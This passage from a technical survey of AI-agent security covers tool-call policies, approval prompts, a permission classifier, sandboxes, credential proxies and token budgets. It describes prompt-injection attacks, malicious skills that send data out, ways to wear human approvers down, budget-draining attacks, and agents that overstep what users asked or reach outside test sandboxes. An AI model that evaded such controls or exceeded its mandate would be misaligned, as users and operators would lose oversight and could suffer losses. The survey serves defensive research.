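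Ji and colleagues measured attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data that agents read while doing banking, travel and office tasks. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.14% without a defence to 0% with SEAgent. They measured legitimate work on a different benchmark, API-Bank. The share of correct tool calls rose slightly in tasks with one tool or with three or more, but fell from 79.27% to 71.34% in tasks with two. SEAgent wrongly flagged two legitimate tasks as attacks, both because the agent had consulted Wikipedia before making a change. The researchers suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit it, so attackers could then plant instructions in a trusted source.

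*Progent* (2025) relies less on rules written in advance. It allows non-sensitive, read-only tools everywhere, and a language model writes further policies for each task and updates them during the run. This saves operators work but makes the limits depend on how well the model interprets the task.

### Conditions written into an agent's instructions

*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) studies excessive actions caused by skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that users install to extend an agent. One skill tracks a user's working sessions. When the user asks for a graph of the past week, the skill also instructs the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account and collect the computer's command history. Sending the report would be reasonable if the user had asked for it, so the same action can be excessive in one task and necessary in another.

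SkillScope does most of its work before the run. It maps the skill's instructions and code, picks out suspicious actions and generates requests that would trigger them. It runs each request with and without the action, and counts the action as over-privileged if the user's request did not authorize it or the task succeeds without it. It then rewrites the skill so that the action happens only under a stated condition, such as the user asking to send the report.

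When the agent later uses the skill, its own language model decides whether the request meets the condition, and no separate program checks that decision. The agent can therefore still send the report, as it could if the restriction were only an instruction in its prompt.

Wu and colleagues tested SkillScope on 200 hand-labelled skills, half of which had over-privileged actions. It correctly identified 472 cases of an over-privileged action in a particular task, and rewriting the skills reduced these to 54, a reduction of 88.56%. That figure leaves out 35 cases that SkillScope missed. If those actions still occurred, the reduction would be about 82%. The experiment did not measure attack success, since many of these actions come from careless design. The researchers attribute some of the 54 remaining cases to agents overlooking the new condition among the surrounding instructions.

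All 249 legitimate tasks still worked after the rewriting. Deleting the over-privileged actions instead left only 144 working. Deletion would have been safer for users who never wanted the report sent, but it broke the skill for those who did.

### Waiting for a person's approval

An approval prompt leaves a permission in place but makes the agent wait for a person's approval before using it, as with the email that needed the analyst's consent. The prompt offers little protection if people approve it without reading. When Anthropic first described auto mode, a feature that replaces most prompts with an automated check, it reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. Most of these requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users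 rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, which suggests that they look more closely at some kinds of request.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with an obviously dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. Still, the decline within a session is what we would expect if people approve prompts out of habit.

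Other studies had similar findings. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers of agent-written code approved 27.9% of submissions when least experienced and 42.4% when most experienced, although better code could explain part of the rise. However, people who refuse less often do not always supervise less. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often.

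Many prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script does.

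Developers have tried several ways to ask for approval less often or more usefully. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approving a whole plan, remembering earlier approvals, skipping prompts inside a sandbox and asking only about risky actions. Remembering approvals saves the most effort but gradually widens what an agent may do. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule for shell commands. Many of these rules allow any Python or Node program, which is almost the same as allowing everything.

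*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tests prompts that tie an approval to the effects of an action. With simulated approvers, agents completed all 97 legitimate AgentDojo tasks with an average of 0.75 prompts per task. But an attacker could wear an approver down with repeated requests. This always worked against one type of simulated approver when the system did not limit the number of prompts. With a limit, it worked 45% to 60% of the time against most designs.

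Auto mode allows file reads and edits inside the project and sends riskier calls to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block them. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot persuade it to allow a call. Auto mode asks the user to decide only after the classifier has blocked three calls in a row or 20 in a session. It also suspends standing rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, because those rules would bypass the classifier.

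In Anthropic's first tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless calls and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier wrongly treated a vague request as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

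### Attacks prevented and legitimate calls refused

A limit that refuses every call would stop every attack, so an attack success rate means little without a measure of legitimate work. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested two current models on 20 AgentDojo banking cases per condition, and no attack succeeded even without a defence. Adding a strict list of approved payees reduced the completion of legitimate tasks from 100% to 80%, because it blocked a payment to someone new. The list also stopped seven calls that attackers had prompted, so it might have been useful against a stronger attack.

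Even a low rate of wrong refusals adds up over a long run. If the classifier in auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless calls, each independently, an agent making 200 such calls would have about a 55% chance of at least one wrong refusal. A wrong refusal does little harm when the agent can try another way, as Anthropic says it usually can, but it does more if the blocked call is the only way to finish the task.

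Several of these papers measure both how well a limit prevents harmful actions and how much legitimate work it allows. Iyer and Babu use their own benchmark for both, while *aiAuthZ*, *Progent* and *Approve What, Exactly?* use AgentDojo. Ji and colleagues use separate benchmarks, so it is hard to tell how much legitimate work SEAgent would have blocked while achieving its 0% attack success rate on AgentDojo. Wu and colleagues compare over-privileged actions with completed tasks. *Bounded Agents* (2026) also uses AgentDojo for both measurements, but inserts the attacker's call directly into the run, as if the attacker already controlled the model. This is a better test of a limit when newer models ignore most planted instructions, because it shows what the limit stops without the model's help.

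An attack success rate can also be too high or too low. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into checks on tool calls. With one model, AgentDojo's reported success rate for attacks in the Slack tasks was 10.5%, but none of the malicious calls that would have changed anything had run. In the banking tasks, the reported rate was 0%, but attackers had diverted payments to payees the user already knew. A list of approved payees does not prevent this, because it checks who receives the money, not who asked for the payment.

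## Sandboxes

A check on a tool call covers only the model's request. If the data-analysis agent asks to run a Python script, the harness can inspect the command but cannot control what the script then does or what other programs it runs. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that attackers often use this gap to reach a restricted tool through an approved one. A sandbox puts the check in the operating system, which every program depends on to open a file or connect to a network.

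Without a sandbox, an agent's commands usually run with all the rights of the user who started the agent. A sandbox makes the operating system start each command with fewer rights, and any program that the command starts has the same limits, as Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*. The user's own rights don't change, so she can still upload a file from her own terminal when the sandbox prevents the agent from uploading it from the same machine.

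### An allowed edit and a blocked upload

Suppose the analyst runs her agent in Codex on a Linux server. A folder holds exported files of the March orders and returns, and she opens it as the workspace, where Codex may make changes. When the model emits a tool call containing a shell command, the harness passes the command to a helper program. OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox*, the helper's documentation, describes how it prepares a process for the command when network access is off:

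1. It uses bubblewrap, a Linux tool that gives a process a restricted view of the machine, to make the whole disk read-only.
2. It makes the workspace writable, then makes a few protected folders inside it read-only again.
3. It gives the process its own network namespace, a separate set of network connections. This one has no connection to the outside.
4. It sets a flag that stops the process from gaining extra privileges, for example through a command that runs programs as the administrator.
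5. It adds a seccomp filter, a list of requests that the kernel (the core of the operating system) will refuse from this process. The list covers network requests.

The helper then runs the command, for example a Python script that corrects a figure in summary.md, a file in the workspace. The kernel allows the script to open the file for writing because the analyst's account has the right to change it and it is in the writable part of the disk. The change is permanent because the workspace is the analyst's real folder, not a copy.

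Next, the agent runs a command that would upload returns.csv to a file-sharing site. The upload program can read the file, but the kernel's filter blocks it from opening a network connection. Without the filter, the upload would still fail because the network namespace has no route out of the server. The program exits with an error, which the harness passes to the model. Codex may then ask the analyst to approve running the command with network access. If she typed the same command in her own terminal, it would upload the file.

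Both results hold whichever program makes the request. The kernel blocks an upload tool and also a Python script that opens its own connection, whereas a rule that blocked the tool by name would miss the script.

The sandbox limits what the agent can do with the user's permissions but cannot add to them. According to Wiesen's account of the Windows version, Windows allows a write only if both the user and a special identity that Codex creates for the sandbox have the right to make it. Making a folder writable in Codex therefore does not let the agent change a file that the analyst herself cannot change.

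### Codex's default limits

OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, published in November 2026, describes the default settings as an attempt to be conservative while still allowing useful work. The table's list of protected folders comes from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The list includes .git, where the version-control program Git keeps a project's history.

| Default | Reason | Legitimate work it prevents |
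|---|---|---|
| Commands can write only in the workspace and temporary folders | The agent can edit the project without asking about each change, but cannot alter the rest of the machine | Editing a second project, or installing a program for the whole machine |
| The folders .git, .codex and .agents in the workspace are read-only | Some of these folders hold Codex's own settings and Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically | Saving finished work to the project's Git history |
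| Commands can read almost any file that the user can read | Compilers and other tools need files from outside the workspace | None, but files that contain passwords or keys may stay readable |
| Commands have no network access | This blocks direct uploads of whatever the commands can read | Downloading a software library, or querying a remote database |

Codex can ask for approval to exceed these limits, so they delay much of the work in the last column but don't prevent it. If the analyst turns off approval prompts and leaves the agent running overnight, that work fails.

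The defaults also depend on one another, since broad read access is easier to accept when commands cannot send anything out. If the analyst turns on network access so that the agent can query the sales database directly, a command could also upload any file she can read. Codex then allows every destination unless she restricts access to named hosts. Even then, it blocks addresses on private networks by default, so she would have to make an exception for a database inside the company.

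She could also block reads of particular files, such as those that store passwords. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, a rule for a specific path overrides a rule for a broader one. If a profile denies access to the Documents folder but allows writing to a folder inside it, the agent can write to the inner folder. In AWS, an explicit denial overrides every grant, and Codex applies the same rule to network hosts. An administrator who knows only one of these rules could easily misjudge what an agent can access under the other.

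NVIDIA's security team considers it mandatory to limit network traffic, writes outside the workspace and changes to configuration files. It also recommends blocking most reads outside the workspace. Codex doesn't do this by default because, according to OpenAI, many ordinary programming tasks would stop working. That is a good reason for software development, where a build may need files from all over the machine, but a weaker one for the data-analysis agent, which needs a folder of exports and a Python installation. Codex has a setting that limits reads to the system files common tools require, and the analyst would probably lose little by using it.

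"No network" applies only to the commands the agent runs. The harness runs outside the sandbox and sends the output of each command to a model in OpenAI's cloud. If the agent prints a file of passwords, the passwords leave the machine, even though a command could not upload them. Codex can also search the web while its commands are offline, by default through an index that OpenAI maintains. Connected apps and MCP servers have separate controls, so an agent whose commands have no network access may still have a working email tool.

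Codex's cloud version handles downloads by splitting a run into two phases. During setup, the container can access the network and any secrets the user has configured, so it can install the software the task needs. Codex then removes the secrets and, unless the user has chosen otherwise, disconnects the network before the agent starts. This works well when the user knows beforehand what software the task needs. An agent that discovers halfway through that it needs another library has the same problem as the agent on the analyst's server.

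### Restricted commands, containers and virtual machines

The Codex sandbox restricts commands in the user's existing environment. OpenAI chose this approach because developers set up their laptops with their own mix of tools, which can be hard to reproduce elsewhere. Its drawbacks depend on what the operating system offers.

macOS includes Seatbelt, which applies a set of rules to a process and everything it starts, so the user has nothing to install. Linux has several mechanisms. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, describes a kernel feature that lets any process restrict itself, even without administrator rights, on top of the existing access controls. Landlock can limit network access as well as files, but an example in the Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock* page shows how coarse a network rule can be. It allows connections on port 443, which nearly every website uses, so the rule cannot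 separate a library's download site from a file-sharing site. Codex filters traffic by host name through a proxy, a program that relays network requests. It now uses Landlock only as a fallback and relies on bubblewrap for policies with nested exceptions, such as a read-only folder inside a writable one.

Windows required more work. Wiesen's team wanted a sandbox that needed no administrator rights, and their early version changed network settings so that common tools sent their traffic to a dead address. This stopped programs that followed the settings, but any program could ignore them, so OpenAI switched to a design that requires administrator rights to set up. The current version runs commands under a separate Windows user and has the firewall block that user's traffic. Codex also has to give that user permission to read many of the analyst's folders.

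A container uses the host's kernel but has its own files and installed programs, so someone has to build an image, a template containing every tool the agent will need. A virtual machine runs a complete operating system with its own kernel.

| Method | What it shares with the host | Setup cost |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted commands | The kernel, the installed programs and every file that the rules leave readable | Little on macOS and Linux, administrator rights on Windows |
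| Container | The kernel and any folders the operator connects | Building and updating an image with the right tools |
| Virtual machine | The hardware and any folders the operator connects | Starting and maintaining a second operating system |

The host's kernel enforces the limits on containers and restricted processes, so a serious flaw in it might let code inside them take control of the whole host. Because agents routinely run unfamiliar code, NVIDIA recommends virtual machines for them. It says, without giving measurements, that a virtual machine's overhead is often modest compared with the time and cost of calling a language model. It ranks gVisor, which handles a program's requests in a separate layer above the host's kernel, between containers and virtual machines.

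Wiesen considered Windows Sandbox, Microsoft's disposable virtual machine, and agreed that it isolates programs more strongly. But it starts with an empty desktop, while Codex needs the user's actual project and tools. Home editions of Windows also don't include it. An empty machine would be much less of a problem for the data-analysis agent, which would need only a small virtual machine with Python and the exported files.

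Setup has also become easier. Willison's *External sandboxes for coding agents* (2026) presents prototypes that let Claude Code, Codex or another agent run all its commands in a separate Linux environment with access only to chosen folders and hosts. One version uses WebAssembly, a format for running code in isolation, and the others use Apple's containers and a virtual machine. The simplest demonstration takes two commands. Companies can rent sandboxes too. Cloudflare's *Agents have their own computers with Sandboxes GA* describes containers that start on request, sleep when idle and resume from saved snapshots, so customers don't pay for unused processor time.

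Passwords, code and customer data from earlier tasks can build up in a sandbox that is reused for weeks. The next task can then read them, even though the sandbox still protects the computer it runs on. NVIDIA suggests creating a new sandbox for each task or rebuilding a long-running one on a schedule, such as every week.

Operators also need to confirm that a sandbox works as intended. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents being tested had reached outside organizations' systems. NVIDIA advises companies to test their sandboxes regularly, and Codex has a command that runs any program under its sandbox limits. The analyst could use that command to try uploading a harmless file before she trusts the agent with the returns data.

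### Using a service without its key

Suppose the agent needs delivery records from a courier company's website to find out whether late parcels caused the returns. The website requires a secret key, and the simplest way to supply it is to put it in a file or setting that the agent's programs can read, but then the agent can also copy it. If the key leaves the sandbox, whoever receives it can use it from any computer until the courier cancels it.

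Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) discusses giving the agent an identity token that it can exchange for short-lived access to a service. A stolen token would soon become useless, but many services do not accept this kind of login.

A credential proxy keeps the key outside the sandbox. The agent's program sends its request without the key, and the sandbox routes it to the proxy, which recognizes the courier's address, adds the key and forwards the request. The agent receives the delivery records but never the key. Strands Box, an open-source sandbox from AWS, gives the agent a placeholder where the key would normally be, so ordinary software works without changes. According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026), an agent that prints its settings finds only the placeholder. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents also keeps credentials out of the environment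 where the model's code runs by separating that environment from the harness, as Help Net Security reports in *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026).

The proxy protects only keys that the operator has moved out of the agent's reach. If the analyst's personal database token is still in a file on the server, Codex's default settings let the agent read it.

A proxy also leaves the key's powers unchanged. If the courier's key can cancel deliveries as well as list them, the agent can cancel deliveries through the proxy. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the agent has that authority without having the key. To prevent this, the company should ask the courier for a read-only key or have the proxy reject requests that do more than read records. Cloudflare's proxy, for example, can modify or cancel a request before sending it.

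Strands Box can base such decisions on what the agent has already done. For example, a rule can block outgoing web requests after the agent reads a file from a folder of customer data, whether through a shell command or a Python script. SEAgent similarly tracks information between tool calls, but with Strands Box the operating system forces the agent's commands and network traffic through the checks. However, if the operator gives the agent direct access to the folder, the reads do not appear in the history that the rule uses, so the later web request goes through.

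This design needs more trusted code than a simple sandbox. Marc Brooker, who described it for AWS, acknowledges that "more code means more opportunity for bugs" and that a bug could let the agent bypass a policy. The simpler design is probably safer for the courier's records, because a small proxy only has to recognize one address and allow one kind of request.

### Effects outside the sandbox

A sandbox limits a process while it runs, but the files the process writes remain afterwards. Other software may later run those files, or act on their contents, with permissions the agent never had. OpenAI warns that writes to scripts, build steps and shared folders are sensitive for this reason.

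Suppose the retail company has a program that reads a file of corrections from the analyst's workspace every night and applies them to the orders table. The agent has no network access or database password, but it can still change the orders table by adding a line to the corrections file. The nightly program is the intermediary, as Alice was for Bob. The kernel correctly allows the write to the workspace, and the database correctly accepts the change from an authorized program.

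A virtual machine would not prevent this if the nightly program could still collect the file. Its stronger isolation protects the host's memory, kernel and other files, but the company has deliberately created a path for the agent's output. To close that path, the company would have to stop collecting the corrections or check them first, for example by having the analyst approve each change to an order.

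Codex protects some files that other software acts on automatically, such as Git hooks and Codex's own settings. It cannot protect all of them, because a coding agent is meant to write programs that people will run. NVIDIA recommends also putting the user's code editor, and everything it starts, inside the sandbox. This keeps more of the agent's code within the sandbox's limits during development, but the finished program will eventually run outside it.

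An agent can also affect things outside its sandbox when people act on its output. If the agent's summary wrongly blames one supplier for the March returns, the finance team may cancel that supplier's contract, even though the agent could write only to a single folder. NVIDIA excludes inaccurate output from its guidance and leaves users to check for it.

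## How budgets on tokens, calls, time and money are enforced

A sandbox limits which files and connections an agent's commands can use, but not how long the agent keeps working. An agent that can write to only one folder can still query its model all night, and every query costs money. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) cites a research system from late 2025 in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days. Nobody noticed until a bill for $47,000 arrived. The agents presumably had permission to send each message, so a limit on the total would have helped, but a rule about single messages would not.

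### What happens when an agent reaches a limit

The table lists the limits operators can set on an agent's resource use and what each one does to a call the agent otherwise has permission to make.

| Limit | Example | Effect on a permitted call |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | 200 tool calls per run | The harness refuses this call and all later ones until somebody raises the budget |
| Rate limit | 10 queries per minute | The service delays or rejects the call, which can succeed a minute later |
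| Timeout | 120 seconds per tool call | The harness stops waiting for a call that has already started |
| Cap on processor time or memory | 60 seconds of processor time, 2 GB of memory | The operating system slows or stops the program partway through, or refuses it more memory |

Only a total budget makes a permission unusable for the rest of the run. A rate limit makes the agent wait, so it does little about costs that build up slowly. SC Media quotes an example from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of the main software security risks. As the conversation grows, the cost of one turn rises from about $0.001 to $0.50 by the hundredth turn. No single request is large enough to trigger a rate limit. If the cost rose evenly, the hundred turns would cost about $25, and many such sessions would cost hundreds of dollars.

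A timeout does not undo a call's effects. An email tool that fails to answer within 120 seconds may still have sent the message, so Zhang's Agent libOS, the runtime whose admission rule includes a budget, never treats a timeout as evidence that the call did not happen.

A script that waits ten minutes for a database uses almost no processor time, even though the elapsed time is ten minutes. Memory, unlike time of either kind, can be reused once a program ends. A memory cap can stop the data-analysis agent from loading the whole orders table at once, but the next script has as much memory available as before.

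A limit on one resource may not restrict the use of another. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, ran agents in a retry loop with a spending cap of $0.0054. Spending reached as much as 1,395% of the cap under frameworks that limited only the number of steps or turns, because those limits don't account for the cost of each call. Operators can combine limits to avoid this. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, capped tokens and also limited each run to 100 model calls, 400 tool calls and 35 minutes, with at most 120 seconds per tool call.

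### The accounting in Agent Contracts

Ye and Tan put an agent's limits into a "contract", together with its inputs, outputs, tools, and conditions for success and termination. The limits form a vector, which is a list with one number for each resource, such as 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services and $5. The harness keeps a matching list of what the agent has used. The utilization of resource i is:

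uᵢ = cᵢ / bᵢ

Here cᵢ is the amount used and bᵢ is the limit. To find out how close the agent is to stopping, the harness takes the largest of these fractions, and includes time as well:

U = max(t / τ, c₁ / b₁, …, cₙ / bₙ)

The time since the contract began is t, and the time allowed is τ. Suppose the data-analysis agent has the limits above and a time limit of 20 minutes. After 6 minutes it has used 60,000 tokens, 45 calls and $1.50. Its utilization is 60% for tokens, 90% for calls, 30% for money and 30% for time, so U is 90%. The agent will soon have to stop even though it has spent less than a third of its money, because running out of any one resource ends the contract.

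One of the paper's rules treats an agent that has used exactly its limit as within budget, and another treats it as in violation. A developer has to choose between them, because the choice determines whether an agent limited to 50 calls can still finish its work after the fiftieth.

When an agent delegates, a conservation rule applies to each resource r:

Σⱼ cⱼ⁽ʳ⁾ ≤ B⁽ʳ⁾

Together, the agents must not use more than the original budget B, even if a parent agent creates sub-agents and they create more. Ye and Tan suggest that the parent hold back 10% to 15% for coordination and surprises. When a sub-agent finishes, its unused budget returns to a common pool.

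In a test of delegation on 50 research topics, each with three agents working in sequence, no violations of the conservation rule were reported. This result covers only the budgets that the parent handed out, which never added up to more than the total. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the harness stopped it. The harness received the token count for a model call only when the call returned, so it could block the next call but not the one that broke the limit. Careful allocation therefore does not guarantee that usage stays within the total unless the harness also prevents each sub-agent from exceeding its budget.

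Another of their experiments compared agents with and without a contract on 70 programming problems. The contract capped tokens at 50,000, halved the maximum number of revisions and showed the agents how much of their budget was left. Agents with the contract used 90% fewer tokens, an average of 3,461 instead of 34,606. They solved 52.9% of the problems instead of 60.0%, but this difference was not statistically significant. The cap was above both averages, so it can have stopped only runs that used unusually many tokens. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the three measures.

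### Two sub-agents and one million tokens

Suppose the analyst's agent has 1,000,000 tokens and starts two sub-agents that draw on the same balance. Sub-agent A studies the returns, and sub-agent B studies the courier's delivery records. Each is about to make a model call that could use up to 600,000 tokens and will actually use 550,000.

A simple balance check compares the size of the call with the remaining budget, then subtracts the amount used when the call returns. Agent libOS can instead reserve the maximum before the call and afterwards deduct only the amount used.

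| Event | Balance check only | Reservation and settlement |
|---|---|---|
| A asks to make its call | The balance is 1,000,000, so the call starts | The runtime reserves 600,000 and leaves 400,000 |
| B asks a moment later | The balance is still 1,000,000, so the call starts | The runtime refuses, because only 400,000 is free |
| The running calls return | The two calls have used 1,100,000, which is 100,000 too many | A has used 550,000, and the runtime returns the other 50,000 |
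| Tokens left | None, with an overspend of 100,000 | 450,000 |

Both sub-agents followed the balance-check rule and still overspent, because neither call had changed the balance when the other started. With reservation, B can split its records into smaller batches and use the remaining 450,000 tokens. The runtime must check the balance and reserve the tokens in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two reservations could overlap in the same way.

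Khan reproduced the problem with three sub-agents that shared a budget of $0.0006. Each call cost $0.00023. With only a balance check, all three calls went ahead and overspent the budget in all 30 trials. When a lock let only one sub-agent at a time check the balance and reserve money, there was no overspending in 30 trials, and one sub-agent ran in each. The settings made the trials nearly identical, so the experiment shows how the error happens but not how often in real systems.

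In Agent libOS, a charge counts against the process that made the call and every process above it, so a sub-agent cannot use tokens that its parent lacks. If the connection drops after A has sent its request, the call's outcome is unknown, and the runtime charges the full 600,000 tokens reserved unless it has a better measurement. It returns the reservation only if it can establish that the call never started. This may waste tokens, but it prevents the sub-agents from using tokens that the provider may already have charged for.

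A parent can also divide the budget beforehand. In *Concordat* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, the parent loses whatever it gives to a sub-agent, so the two cannot spend the same tokens. If the analyst's agent gave 500,000 tokens to each sub-agent, they could not overspend the shared total. However, neither could make its 600,000-token call, although the undivided budget would have covered one of them. Similarly, when Khan split $0.0006 among three sub-agents, none could run because each share was smaller than the reservation for a single call.

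### How much to reserve

A reservation needs an upper bound on what the call will cost. The harness can count or estimate the input tokens before it sends a request, and most model services let it cap the output. Adding the input count to the output cap gives a maximum, which gets around the difficulty that Ye and Tan describe. This does not work for some reasoning models, which produce hidden tokens as they reason. Khan notes that providers charge for these tokens although the usual output cap does not limit them, so operators need the provider's controls on reasoning.

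A cautious estimate also stops work before the budget is spent. Khan's default method reserves four to six times what calls cost. In a trial with a cap of $0.05, it allowed 22 tasks and refused 18 after spending $0.0404. At the average cost per task, the remaining money would have paid for about five more. Asking the provider to count the input tokens makes the reservation almost exact, but adds roughly one to two seconds to each call. That delay would annoy an analyst waiting for a reply, but would hardly matter for overnight work.

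### Reported overruns

Khan also collected reports of agents that had exceeded their budgets or spent far more than their users expected. He searched the problem reports of 21 open-source projects, each with at least 1,000 stars on GitHub, for terms such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop". The search produced 167 candidates, of which he kept 110. Sixty-three of the 110 were confirmed incidents. The other 47 were mostly requests for a budget feature or statements by maintainers that their project lacked one.

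One user reported the largest loss, about $2,150. Another lost $235 in four days when Claude Code got stuck in a loop while shortening its conversation history. In a third case, a component that monitored an agent's work used as many as 2 million tokens in one model call, so monitoring became the main expense.

Khan sorted all 110 entries by cause:

- Agents kept retrying something that failed (27 entries).
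- Users or developers could not see the true cost (22).
- The conversation sent to the model kept growing (13), or stored data increased costs (13).
- The framework had no working budget feature (12).
- Several sub-agents spent from one balance, as in the example above (11).
- The software silently dropped settings meant for the model provider (6), or images and other media cost far more than expected (6).

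These counts are approximate. A second person sorted the entries independently, and agreement on the causes was only moderate, at 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was much higher, at 0.84, on whether an entry was an incident, a feature request or something else.

The collection shows that overruns recur in many separately developed projects. It cannot show how common they are, since Khan searched for failures and picked some projects because they had reported failures. It also leaves out closed products. He reports finding no case in which a project prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it, but users rarely file problem reports when an overrun is prevented.

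### Budgets that a program cannot copy

Some of these errors are bugs in the program that tracks budgets, and a compiler can catch them before the program runs. A compiler translates code into a form that a computer can run, and rejects code that breaks the language's rules. Khan wrote a library in Rust, a language whose rules can forbid a program to use a value more than once. With this library, the compiler rejects a program that gives its budget to sub-agent A and then gives the same budget to sub-agent B. It also rejects a program that copies a budget or keeps spending one it has already divided.

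The library enforces the spending cap with ordinary arithmetic while the program runs, because the compiler has no information about what a model call costs. The cap holds only if the cost estimates are high enough and the provider reports usage honestly. With a single agent, a four-line Python counter using the same estimates worked equally well. A Python program with a correct lock also prevented three sub-agents from overspending. The advantage of the Rust version is that forgetting the lock produces an error message rather than overspending.

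This helps with few of the reported incidents. Khan says the library fixes the underlying problem in only one of his groups, the 12 entries in which the framework had no working budget. It limits the cost of a retry loop but does not fix its cause. None of the 21 projects uses Rust. The protection also does not cover a budget shared between separate programs.

Rules about copying also do not prevent arithmetic errors. An early version of *Concordat* accepted negative amounts when a parent divided its budget, so a parent with 1,000,000 tokens could give a sub-agent −500,000 and have 1,500,000 left. The developers have since fixed this. Khan's library stores budgets as numbers that cannot be negative, so it would not have had this error.

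### Draining someone else's budget

An attacker can use an agent's budget to make a permission unusable without revoking it. Suppose the data-analysis agent reads a supplier's website to learn about a faulty batch, and an attacker has added a list of "related notices" to a page. Each notice links to several more. The agent keeps following the links until it has used all 200 of its tool calls. It still has permission to email the finance team, but it has no calls left to send the summary. The attacker needed no access to the company's database, email or budget settings.

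If ten analysts' agents share one model-provider key and the company caps spending on it, a single poisoned page could use up the budget and stop all of them until the cap resets. Without a cap, the same attack would run up the company's bill, which security researchers call denial of wallet. A cap therefore limits the financial loss from an attack but can make it easier for the attacker to stop legitimate work. Separate budgets for each user and task would at least confine the interruption to the agent that read the page.

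Forcepoint, a company that sells security products, simulated an attack of this kind. According to SC Media, a research agent with no call budget or limit on nested searches made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. An agent with both limits, and a mechanism that stops a run when its tasks multiply too quickly, made one call at a cost of $0.02. The tool was simulated, and Forcepoint chose both the price of a call and the maximum of 500. It had not seen the attack in the real world. The comparison also measures only spending, and an agent that stops after one call has probably done little research.

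OWASP covers such attacks under "unbounded consumption", which rose from tenth place in its 2025 list of risks for language-model applications to sixth in 2026. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that practitioners' votes counted for 75% of the ranking and data from 6,639 incidents for the rest. It attributes the rise to practitioners taking the exhaustion of resources and money more seriously. The rise is therefore better evidence of concern among practitioners than of an increase in attacks.

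### Bounded Autonomy's defence

Chen and colleagues designed a defence for agents that read material an attacker may have altered. They consider three attacks: adding text that stays in the conversation and uses tokens at every later call, returning one enormous tool result, and sending false error messages to make the agent retry.

The operator's software first loads a fixed plan that divides the task into subtasks. Each subtask receives tokens once, and the agent cannot get more by retrying, restarting or renaming the subtask. The software estimates the amount from earlier runs without attacks. It has to cover the largest temporary reservation as well as the final use:

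Y = max{Σⱼ cⱼ, maxⱼ(c₁ + … + cⱼ₋₁ + qⱼ)}

Here cⱼ is the number of tokens call j actually uses and qⱼ is the number the software reserves for it. If a subtask makes two calls, and each uses 10,000 tokens but requires a reservation of 26,000, the subtask uses 20,000 tokens in total but needs a budget of 36,000. This is because the first call has already used 10,000 tokens when the software reserves 26,000 for the second.

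All model and tool calls go through a gateway, a program that the agent cannot bypass. The gateway handles each call in four steps:

1. It reserves the maximum number of tokens that a model call could use. For a tool call, it checks separate limits such as the number of calls.
2. It records that the call is about to start and sends it.
3. It charges the actual use and returns the rest of the reservation.
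4. It checks the result and any side effects before it gives the result to the agent.

When a subtask ends, the software checks the company's own records, such as an order's status, to confirm that the agent did the work. It then replaces the conversation with a short set of facts for the next subtask, so an attacker's text does not keep adding to the cost.

If a subtask runs out of tokens or repeats itself without progress, the software stops it and may let it retry from the last verified state. Retries use a separate pool of 10% of the run's tokens. A run can have at most three retries, and nothing refills the pool, so an attacker can't keep obtaining more tokens by causing repeated interruptions.

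Chen and colleagues tested the defence on 127 customer-service and similar tasks from the τ²-bench benchmark. The comparison agent had the same plan but none of the new budget controls. Without an attack, the two agents each completed 76% of the tasks with the model Qwen3.8-Flash and used about 180,000 tokens per task. The table gives the results for the strongest version of each attack.

| Attack | Tokens without the defence | Tokens with it | Tasks completed without and with it |
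|---|---|---|---|
| Four additions of text to the conversation | 274,700 | 212,800 | 57% and 43% |
| One tool result with 512 KiB of added text | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 3 percentage points fewer with the defence |
| Four false timeouts | 218,300 | 207,200 | 43% and 48% |

The defence worked best against the enormous tool result, where it cut token use by 77%. It saved much less in the other two attacks, and under the first of these the defended agent completed fewer tasks than an undefended one. Token use followed a similar pattern with a second model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but with that model the defended agent also completed fewer tasks under the strongest false-timeout attack.

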